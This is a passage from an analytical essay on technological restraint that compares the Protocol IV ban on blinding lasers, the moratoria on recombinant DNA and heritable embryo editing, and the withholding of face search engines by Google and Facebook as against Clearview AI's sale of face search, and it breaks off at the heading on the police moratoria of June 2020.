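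The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written that year with a Harvard law clinic, says that nobody had ever produced the weapons. This is too strong, given the American prototypes and the device that Norinco offered for sale. The evidence about use is better than the evidence about stocks, because large numbers of soldiers with burned retinas would be hard to hide, while a state could secretly keep a few hundred blinding lasers without breaking any rule or injuring anyone.

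People still shine lasers at pilots. The American aviation regulator recorded 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft from January to July 2026, a fall of 24 percent (AirPro News, *FAA Reports 24% Drop in Laser Strikes on Aircraft in 2026*, 2026). It was the third yearly fall in a row, but the regulator called the number "still too high" (Washenko, *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*, 2026). These civil aviation incidents are not evidence of whether states comply with the ban, but they show how easily people can get a laser that troubles a pilot. In 2023, the US Air Force decided to issue protective eyewear to its aircrews after a surge in laser pointer incidents (Cohen, *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge*, 2023).

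The Philippine Coast Guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship blinded Philippine crew members with a laser on 6 February 2023, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). In November 2025 Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, said that the Russian spy ship Yantar had directed lasers at the pilots of surveillance aircraft north of Scotland, according to Defense News' *UK defense secretary warns Russia over spy ship course* (2025). Even if both accusations are accurate, neither act breached Protocol IV. Its ban on use covers weapons designed to blind permanently, and the negotiators meant it for armed conflict. Austria proposed applying the protocol in peacetime too, and seven states preferred a rule covering all circumstances, but the conference limited it to international and civil wars.

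The ban did not stop armies from building laser weapons for other purposes, although the fear that it would block military laser technology was one reason governments hesitated in 1995. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a US Army laser on the country's southern border has destroyed 11 drones since it became operational, and that the Army says drone activity there has fallen by 75 percent.

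### Why the ban held

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic suggest that stigma helped keep even states outside the protocol from using the weapons. The campaign had worked hard to create that stigma. The ICRC put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its brochure, and medical associations and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban. Timing may also have helped. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) treats the laser ban as a successful example of acting early, since governments have much less influence over a technology once it is cheap and widespread.

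Banning a weapon early does not always prevent its use, though. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas before any army had used them, but both sides fired gas shells in the First World War.

Crootof puts more weight on the weapon's limited value. States knew exactly how little they were giving up. They could keep using lasers for aiming and other purposes, and they had dazzlers, which American forces used in Iraq and which often achieve the same military result as permanent blinding.

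Human Rights Watch's interviews in 1995 support her. People who worked on the American programmes gave its researchers little reason to think the weapons were useful. Long-range precision weapons could already do most of what a laser could against tanks, and a soldier firing a laser could not easily see whether the beam had hit or how far it had missed by. A senior Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. But the Marine Corps ranked a laser countermeasure system fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment it most needed for close combat, and an Army general thought lasers would be ideal for peacekeeping.

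The campaign against blinding lasers was probably decisive in the Pentagon's 1995 decision to cancel its programme. Doubts about the weapons' military value were already years old when the Pentagon signed a contract for 50 of them, so those doubts alone do not explain the cancellation. It came five weeks after the contract, following a public report, letters from Congress and the start of a negotiation. The weapons' weakness did make the campaign's job easy, because Perry found few senior officers willing to defend them.

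Unlike giving up its own lasers, a treaty also offered the United States some protection against other countries' lasers, which American troops feared. A Pentagon spokesman explained the cancellation partly as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. Participants at a 1991 ICRC meeting had concluded that rich countries would have these weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic think this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

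### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, often cite Protocol IV as a precedent. Crootof thinks they are mistaken. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, to list twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. They include an ineffective weapon, an available substitute, a clear and narrow prohibition, and violations that others can detect. Many of the twelve applied to blinding lasers, but she thinks only one, an active campaign, clearly applies to autonomous weapons. Such weapons can react faster than people and go where people could not survive, and nobody can easily tell from the outside whether a machine or a person chose the target.

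Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it argues that this difference makes a ban more urgent. Crootof rightly replies that the argument does not address whether states would agree to one. A greater danger is a better reason to want a ban, but the military advantage that creates the danger also gives states a reason to refuse.

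Landmines are a harder case for her argument. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. Armies had used mines for generations and considered them effective, but campaigners still won a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, partly by gathering evidence from field hospitals and partly by publishing studies that disputed the mines' military value. So a weapon's usefulness is partly a matter of opinion, which a campaign can change. But China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the treaty. The ban is good evidence that many states will give up a weapon they think useful, but not that the strongest military powers will.

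Rosert and Sauer also doubt that the laser campaign is a good model, for a different reason. Blinding lasers were a recognisable kind of weapon with one horrifying effect, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it causes no characteristic injury. Rosert and Sauer would argue that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine violates human dignity, because better technology could weaken campaigners' objection that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. They would replace the proposed ban with a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, and try to get the parties to the 1980 convention to decide by majority vote. In May 2020, 30 of those parties supported a ban, but Rosert and Sauer thought the coalition was too small and lacked an influential government to lead it.

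Their disagreement with Crootof is smaller than it appears, because she also favours regulation. She would prefer states to negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. The difficulty is getting the states that matter most to agree. In 1995 the laser negotiators had to win over one declared opponent of a ban, which was already losing interest in the weapon. By Crootof's account, most states developing autonomous weapons in 2015 were indifferent to a ban or openly against it.

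## Editing human embryos: a moratorium that one scientist broke

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Many countries outlawed this long before anyone could do it. After a practical editing tool became available in 2012, leading researchers also asked one another to hold back. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Three children were born from his experiment, and they are still the only people known to have grown from edited embryos.

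### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists who call for restraint often cite a pause from the 1970s. Scientists had just learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA, and to multiply it in bacteria. Most laboratories used a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, and some researchers feared that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape and infect people.

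In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main method of cloning genes, so some of those asking for the pause had a lot to lose from it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the signatories did not ask for a halt to a third kind of experiment, putting ordinary animal DNA into plasmids, but said it should "not be undertaken lightly".

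The pause would last until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The letter called for an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, to write guidelines.

In February 1975, participants met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that every experiment should be designed with containment that matched its estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Low-risk work could go on in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside. Most of the research could resume, but the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories that ignored them risked losing their grants. The agency relaxed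 the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The pause ended as planned largely because scientists could meet the condition themselves. They had to decide how to contain bacteria in a laboratory, and the people at the meeting had the knowledge to do that. The organisers kept the agenda narrow, leaving out the ethics of altering human beings and the subject of biological warfare, at about the time the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat. It also helped that nearly everyone wanted the experiments to resume.

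*Trust in Science* finds a similar sequence in the debate over embryo editing: informal talks among peers, a published letter asking for a ban, and then a larger conference. But this time the debate was about altering human beings, so the scientists could not leave out the ethics of doing so.

### How an edit passes to descendants

Every cell in the body descends from one fertilised egg, including the cells that make eggs or sperm. An edit made at the one-cell stage can therefore reach all of them. People have two copies of most genes and pass on one, so if the edit changed a single copy, each of the person's children has an even chance of inheriting it. If it changed both, every child inherits an edited copy. Gene therapies for existing patients change only cells that don't make eggs or sperm, such as blood stem cells, so the patient's children don't inherit the change.

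CRISPR made embryo editing practical. It uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the break. The repair often adds or removes a few letters, which can disable the gene. Researchers can also supply a piece of DNA for the cell to copy, but cells often repair the break without it.

The two most important errors are off-target edits and mosaicism. An off-target edit changes a part of the genome that the researchers did not intend to change, usually one that resembles the target. It could disrupt a healthy gene and cause disease. Mosaicism means that the embryo's cells do not all have the same DNA, for instance because the edit reached only some of them. If unedited cells go on to form the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may not work. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and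 ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains why doctors cannot reliably check an embryo for these errors. They can test a few cells removed from the embryo, but those cells may differ from the rest, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

The first published attempt, by a Chinese team in 2015, showed both errors. The team used embryos that could never become babies because each had been fertilised by two sperm. According to *Genome Editing Redefines Precision Medicine in the Cardiovascular Field*, CRISPR changed the intended gene in 52 percent of the embryos that survived, and about one in seven of those edited embryos copied the DNA that the team had supplied. Some embryos were mosaics, and two of the six that the team examined more closely had an off-target edit.

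A newer method called base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University used it on one-cell human embryos. According to Slaughter (2026), in *Article Watch, August 2026*, the team's first report, posted in May before peer review, described embryos with no large deletions. But the version that Nature published in September did report large deletions, though much less often than with CRISPR. In some experiments every cell had the intended edit, but the editor also made unpredictable changes elsewhere as the embryos grew. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* quotes Egli as saying that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients.

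Few couples need embryo editing, which makes restraint easier. Doctors can already create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and transfer one that has not inherited a genetic disease. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for example, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of being unaffected. Editing would offer something new only to the very few couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder. Wits University reports that scientists do not know which changes would prevent common illnesses such as diabetes, or raise intelligence, because many genes and the environment affect both. If scientists learned how to make such changes, companies could have a far larger market.

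### From the 2015 summit to the twins

In December 2015 American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit on gene editing in Washington. Its organisers supported laboratory research on embryos but said it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited one until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers avoided the word "moratorium", as *After China's gene-edited baby debacle, CRISPR scientists want a moratorium* (HOWRB, 2019) points out.

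The second condition was much vaguer than anything in the 1974 letter. The organisers did not say which society had to agree, how anyone would measure agreement, or who would announce it. In 2017 a committee of the American academies moved away from this condition, saying that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and after more research. Someone eager to go first could have read these demanding requirements as permission.

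He Jiankui, who had trained at Rice and Stanford and worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people are born without a working copy and strongly resist the virus, but the team's edits did not reproduce that natural mutation, and nobody had tested whether they would give the same protection. One of the twins had changes in both copies of the gene. The other had a change in only one, so she could probably still catch HIV. The team knew this before it transferred her embryo.

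The twins did not need gene editing to protect them from HIV. Clinics can wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the embryo, and people can avoid infection later in life by ordinary means. Editing exposed the twins to the risk of off-target edits and mosaicism for a benefit that remains unproven.

The experiment was kept from the public, but several American scientists knew something about it. Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice, worked with him on the project. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected. Three Stanford scientists had also discussed the plans with He Jiankui. The university later cleared them of misconduct and said they had raised serious concerns with him. None of the scientists went public. There was no international body to report to, and scientists who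 disapproved could tell themselves that a private warning was enough.

On 25 November 2018 Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, exposed the trial, which he had found in a Chinese registry. Within hours the Associated Press reported the births in a story it had been preparing with He Jiankui's cooperation, and the scientist released videos about the twins. Three days later he presented his data at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. David Baltimore, who chaired the meeting and had signed the 1974 letter, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

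In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethics documents. It also revealed the birth of a third gene-edited child, as Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* reports. Chinese regulations had forbidden the procedure since 2003, but no criminal law specifically covered it until 2021.

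The punishment probably discouraged others, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the public outrage. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to block HIV and later to prevent inherited deafness. Unlike He Jiankui, he announced his plan in advance. Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

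### The argument over a formal moratorium

In March 2019 *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, called on governments to commit publicly to allowing no pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, and suggested five years. Laboratory research could continue. Once the period ended, a country could permit a particular use only if it announced its intention, spent perhaps two years consulting other countries, justified the use and established broad agreement among its own people. The eighteen signatories, scientists and ethicists from seven countries, included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause, and two of the scientists who developed CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The NIH endorsed the proposal.

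The proposal fixed some of the 2015 statement's flaws by specifying who had to agree and giving governments a date by which to revisit the question. But it still did not define broad agreement, and it relied on government pledges that nobody could enforce.

Baltimore opposed the proposed moratorium, although he and Berg had been on the same side in 1974. He thought that rules should stay flexible as the science changed, and that a moratorium would give people a fixed idea of what scientists would not do and for how long. Jennifer Doudna, another developer of CRISPR, did not sign either. The heads of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society preferred an international commission that would work out the scientific and ethical requirements, alongside a committee at the World Health Organization. On this view, a clear list of what a responsible clinic had to prove would guide it better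 than a ban.

According to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, critics also argued that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted in secret and against a clear consensus. That is probably true, but it is a weak argument against a moratorium, because most scientists are not like him and the same objection applies to the requirements the critics preferred. A formal ban might also have made it easier for the people who knew about his work to report it, since they could have pointed to a rule he was breaking.

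In 2020 the academies' commission said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It said the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with few or no other ways to have a healthy, genetically related child. In 2021 the World Health Organization's committee recommended a way to report illegal or unsafe experiments confidentially, which had been missing in 2018. Governments never adopted the moratorium, but the practical advice hardly changed. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being.

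Permanence is one of the main reasons for treating embryos differently from patients. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that the case for prohibition is weaker if molecular methods can reverse an edit. Reversal might protect later generations, but it would do less for the first child, who could be ill before anyone noticed that the edit had gone wrong.

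### Laws and an American budget clause

The most complete count of national rules is *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, which Françoise Baylis and three colleagues published in The CRISPR Journal in 2020. They looked at 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Far fewer countries had rules on editing embryos purely for laboratory research, which 23 prohibited and 11 explicitly allowed.

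The survey shows wide formal agreement but overstates the strength of the barrier, because it counts guidelines and ethics codes as well as laws, some of which carry no penalty. He Jiankui broke an existing prohibition in China. The remaining countries had ambiguous rules or none, so a clinic seeking a permissive country would have some choice.

No US law makes heritable editing a crime, but since late 2015 Congress has attached a clause, or rider, to the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone who wants to test a new medical product on people must first apply to the FDA. The rider forbids the agency to spend money acknowledging an application that involves embryos with heritable changes, and treats any such application as never received, so the trial cannot lawfully begin, however good its safety data are. Congress must renew the rider every year. A House subcommittee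 dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

The rider stops trials but not research. A separate budget clause, about thirty years old, bars federal funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so American teams use private money. Private funding also removes a safeguard, because federal ethics review is compulsory only for federally funded work. Universities usually review the research anyway, but the law does not require it, the bioethicist Megan Allyse told Scientific American. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher, told the magazine that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli replied that his results showed harm, which would discourage clinical use. His work stayed within the 2015 summit's recommendations because nobody used the embryos for a pregnancy.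 If researchers had an informal agreement against editing embryos at all, it was stricter than those recommendations.

Other countries are still working out their rules. South Africa published research ethics guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. One participant, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar, argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover editing, according to Wits University. That month two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for enforceable international rules, as *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports.

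### The start-ups

In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year international ban on heritable editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. They cited safety, the lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The Center, which campaigns against heritable editing, considered the statement significant because major biotechnology companies belong to these organisations. Those companies also have a commercial reason to support a ban, since a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in their treatments for patients.

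By then investors had begun to back firms with the opposite aim. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced the Manhattan Project, a company soon renamed Manhattan Genomics. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company said it would edit embryos only to prevent disease. It closed after about four months. Tie blamed a conflict with her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, who blamed disagreements over a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands. Tie said she had returned the investors' money.

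Another firm, Bootstrap Bio, stopped work in late 2025. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED that it had promising laboratory results but had run out of money (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Neither closure counts as restraint, because both founders wanted to continue. The legal barriers may still have contributed, since investors have less reason to fund a product that its maker cannot test or sell at home.

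Preventive, founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, has more money. It emerged in October 2025 with $30 million, and its backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with his husband Oliver Mulherin. Harrington says the company works only on hereditary disease and will not attempt a birth until laboratory research shows the technique is safe. The journalist Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate. He has suggested editing might one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle.

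Under its pledge, Preventive itself decides when the evidence is good enough. The company has also looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser, according to *Build-A-Baby* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics). In a statement quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), Harrington argued that editing could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century" if it proved safe.

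Tie started again in March 2026 with Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, on severe inherited diseases. In September the company was testing its technology on cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal barrier through state "right to try" laws, which let seriously ill patients use unapproved treatments. The plan looks doubtful because these laws generally require a treatment to have passed an early safety trial, and the rider prevents embryo editing from having one.

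No company has announced a pregnancy, but the pressure on the moratorium has changed. He Jiankui hid his work and could expect his peers to condemn him, whereas the new firms work openly, have wealthy backers and hope to change the law.

### Britain's licensed route for mitochondrial donation

Britain has allowed one kind of heritable change to embryos, mitochondrial donation, under licence. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own small set of genes, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor, and a daughter can pass those mitochondria on to her own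 children.

Mitochondrial replacement does not rewrite any gene, so it avoids off-target edits. But some faulty mitochondria travel with the nucleus and can multiply, which creates a problem similar to mosaicism.

British law already prohibited using altered embryos in a pregnancy. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, Parliament voted in 2015 to exempt only mitochondrial donation. A clinic needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the country's fertility regulator, which must also approve each patient. The regulator licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that eight children had been born to seven women. All the children were healthy or developing normally, although three had detectable levels of faulty mitochondria, too low to be expected to cause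 disease.

This is what the supporters of a regulated pathway wanted for gene editing. Parliament decided whether society accepted the technique, a question the 2015 summit had left to an undefined consensus. The regulator decided whether it was safe enough for each patient. The doctors had a legal way to proceed, so they had less reason to act in secret.

The British system had no power over clinics elsewhere. In 2016, before Newcastle had its licence, a team led by the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation. It made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, because American rules did not allow the procedure. The FDA told Zhang in 2017 to stop marketing the technique. The boy's parents declined long-term monitoring, so doctors lost much of what they could have learned from the first case. The Newcastle team, by contrast,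 offers the families follow-up examinations as their children grow.

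## Face search: withheld by Google and Facebook, sold by Clearview AI

By 2011 Google had built software that could name many of the people in pictures of a room. Facebook engineers later built something similar. Neither company released its system, although no US federal law prohibited it and, unlike the geneticists, they had no agreement with their peers to hold back. Smaller companies then sold face search to the police and the public. Google and Facebook have still not done so, but by 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, had put the code for a limited version into an app on millions of phones.

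### How a face becomes searchable

A face search engine turns a photograph into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. Software finds the face in the picture, crops it and straightens it. A neural network, a program that has learned from examples, then converts the face into a list of fixed length, which engineers call an embedding or faceprint. In FaceNet, a system that Google researchers published in 2015, the list had 128 numbers. The researchers trained the network on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted it until the first person's two lists were closer to each other, by a set margin, than to the other person's. To measure the distance between two lists, the software subtracts one from the other, squares the differences and adds up the squares.

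The engine needs a large collection of faceprints, each linked to the web page where the photograph appeared. It measures the distance between the new faceprint and each one in the collection, then shows the closest matches first. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, demonstrated this to a Harvard audience by uploading a photograph of herself to PimEyes, a public face search site. She got back more than a dozen others, all of her, with links (Harvard Gazette, 2023).

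A face search engine compares a stranger's face with those of millions or billions of people, most of whom never agreed to take part. Unlocking a phone uses the same kind of comparison, but the phone checks the face only against its owner's, and the owner has agreed to this. When Facebook suggested tags for photographs, it mainly chose among the user's friends. Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* similarly distinguishes authentication from "mass identification".

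The size of the collection also makes errors more likely. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A stranger would have a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking someone's phone, but a search through three billion photographs would produce about 3,000 false matches. A face search engine therefore needs to be much more accurate than a phone lock, or needs a person to check its results, and people are often bad at picking an unfamiliar face out of similar ones.

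### Google's decision

By 2010, Google was withholding face search. That February it had infuriated critics by launching Buzz, a social network that made lists of users' frequent email contacts public by default. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, told the Financial Times that anything Google did with face recognition would be "highly, highly planned, discussed and reviewed", according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*.

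In March 2011 Hartmut Neven, who directed Google's image-recognition engineering, said in CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* (2011) that the company could already connect names with public pictures on Facebook, Flickr and similar sites. His team was designing a version that would identify only people who had ticked a box to allow it. Such projects had often stalled because people at Google worried about how privacy advocates would react. Neven said that people asked for face search all the time, but Google had to be far more conservative than "a little startup that has nothing to lose". A spokesman told The Next Web that Google would not add face recognition to Goggles, its image search app, without strong privacy protections.

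In May of that year Schmidt, by then executive chairman, said that building a face database would cross "the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to do it. According to Spak (2011), in *Google*, he also predicted that some other company would. On 31 May he told a technology conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built, looked at and decided to stop. Later that year, at the University of Minnesota, he said the system had a 50 percent chance of identifying a person from a front-on photograph if at least 13 pictures of that person were online, the Star Tribune reported.

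Google showed restraint, though it gave up less than Schmidt's warnings suggest. It had the capability, and users wanted it. Google's reasons included harm to other people: Neven mentioned women who feared that a man could photograph them in a bar and find their address, and Schmidt worried about dictators. Google was also protecting its reputation, and in the week of Neven's interview it accepted independent privacy reviews every two years to settle a federal complaint about Buzz. None of these reasons was an immediate cost of running the product. But a search engine that failed half the time, even on good photographs, was less tempting than the one Clearview later sold.

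Google kept working on face recognition, and within weeks of Schmidt's statement it bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a company in the field. Simpson (2011), in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, took the purchase as a sign that Schmidt was out of touch with his own company. Simpson was right that the research continued, but Google kept its narrower commitment because it never sold a search engine for identifying strangers by face.

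Google set a vague condition for allowing face recognition on its Glass eyewear. When it barred the feature on 31 May 2013, it repeated that it would first need "strong privacy protections", according to *Google nixes face-recognition features in Glass eyewear* (Chapman, 2013). Google did not define these protections or name anyone outside the company who would judge them. In May 2026, it showed new smart glasses without fully explaining how they would handle facial recognition, according to *Google Unveils Android XR Smart Glasses, Powered by Gemini AI* (Campus Technology, 2026).

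### Facebook's internal versions

Facebook built a phone app between 2015 and 2016 that let its employees point a camera at someone and see a name. The company said the app could recognise only employees and those of their Facebook friends who had turned face recognition on, according to Vice's *Here’s What Facebook’s Internal Facial Recognition App Looked Like*. A spokesperson said the company often built such software to learn about new technologies, and it had discontinued this app, Gizmodo reported.

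Hill reported in the New York Times in September 2023 that a Facebook engineer, Tommer Leyvand, had tried a later experiment in early 2017. He strapped a smartphone to the brim of his baseball cap, and the device spoke the names of people it recognised. Six years later, Hill wrote, the company had released nothing like it and Leyvand had left for Apple (quoted in Schneier 2023, *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition*). Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in 2021 that a device able to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate it with the public, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

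Hill says that both companies could identify strangers, though Facebook itself claimed less. She is probably right, because Facebook had an enormous collection of named faces and seems to have limited the app to consenting friends by choice. But Facebook published no test of the app on strangers, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

Facebook also appears to have held back out of patience more than Google did. In its review of Hill's book, SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes her as writing that the company "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through". A firm waiting for another to take the blame is still holding back, but probably only until others have made the product acceptable.

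### FindFace, PimEyes and Clearview

The Russian company NTechLab opened FindFace to the public in 2016, about five years after Schmidt's announcement. Users uploaded a photograph, and the service searched profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Some soon used it to expose women who had appeared in pornography. Fortune (2017) mentioned a reportedly very popular Russian app, probably FindFace, that was advertised as a way to identify women from a photograph. NTechLab closed the public service in 2018 and concentrated on governments and businesses.

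PimEyes, created by two Polish programmers, searches the open web for faces. Hill tried it on colleagues with their consent, and it recognised one through a Covid mask and found another in the crowd around a basketball star. In a talk published by UVA Law, she said a $30 monthly subscription bought 25 searches a day. The site told customers to search only for themselves but had no technical control to enforce this. One heavy user told her he had used it to find the real names of women in pornography, and had then searched for naked pictures of his female Facebook friends.

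Clearview AI, a New York start-up, went furthest with face search. Its technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's heads. The company copied photographs from social media and other public websites without asking the people in them. It had about three billion photographs when Hill learned of the company in 2019, and Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* reports that it later advertised more than 40 billion.

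Clearview, which had not planned to sell to the police, first offered its app to hotels, property companies and billionaires, as Hill told Hendrix (2023) in *Your Face Belongs to Us*. A security executive vetting the app for a property company had once worked for the New York police and introduced Clearview to them. Individual officers could get a free trial by sending an email. They told colleagues elsewhere, and the app spread between departments before the public had heard of it. A Florida detective ran a stack of unsolved cases through it and got one match after another. Clearview submitted its software to the federal testing agency only years later.

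Police also made serious mistakes with it. Officers in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Clearview had matched his face to that of a thief in a shop's camera footage, and investigators treated his many Facebook friends in New Orleans as confirmation. He spent a week in jail. Hill knew of about half a dozen wrongful arrests from face recognition, and defence lawyers told her there were more.

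### Conscience, accuracy and exposure to lawsuits

Hill first assumed that Clearview had made a technical breakthrough. After learning what Google and Facebook had built, she decided that Clearview's breakthrough was its willingness to violate an ethical taboo that richer companies had respected.

Much of the evidence supports her. Neven described essentially the same product in 2011. Google and Facebook withheld it but published much of the method behind it, and by 2016 academics had released free software based on FaceNet. A programmer with no background in the field could therefore build on this work, and Ton-That said that he was "standing on the shoulders of giants".

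But the technology of 2011 was much worse than that of 2017. Schmidt's system was right half the time under good conditions, whereas Clearview claimed an accuracy of about 98.6 percent, Hill told Apple News. These figures come from different tests, and Clearview's was a sales claim, so the gap between them is imprecise. Still, police officers told Hill that Clearview could handle hats, glasses and averted faces that their older tools could not. Neural networks and the billions of photographs that people had posted and labelled had improved the whole field. Weak technology therefore probably explains some of the early restraint that Hill credits to ethics.

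"Ethical" also covers two differences between the firms, since Clearview had fewer scruples than Google and much less to lose. Neven had predicted the second difference when he compared Google with a start-up. A scandal over face search could have damaged Google's advertising business and brought regulators back, while Clearview had no other business to damage. Hill thinks someone else would probably have built the product if Ton-That had not, and FindFace already had. Her claim about ethics is right for Clearview, which invented little of the underlying method, but the large firms held back at least partly because they feared the consequences.

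*Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) reported that most industry watchers expected the large companies to release them eventually, as they had released chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later they had not. A likely reason is that face search engines took few customers from Google or Meta. Losing the police market to Clearview cost them very little.

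### The police moratoria of June 2020

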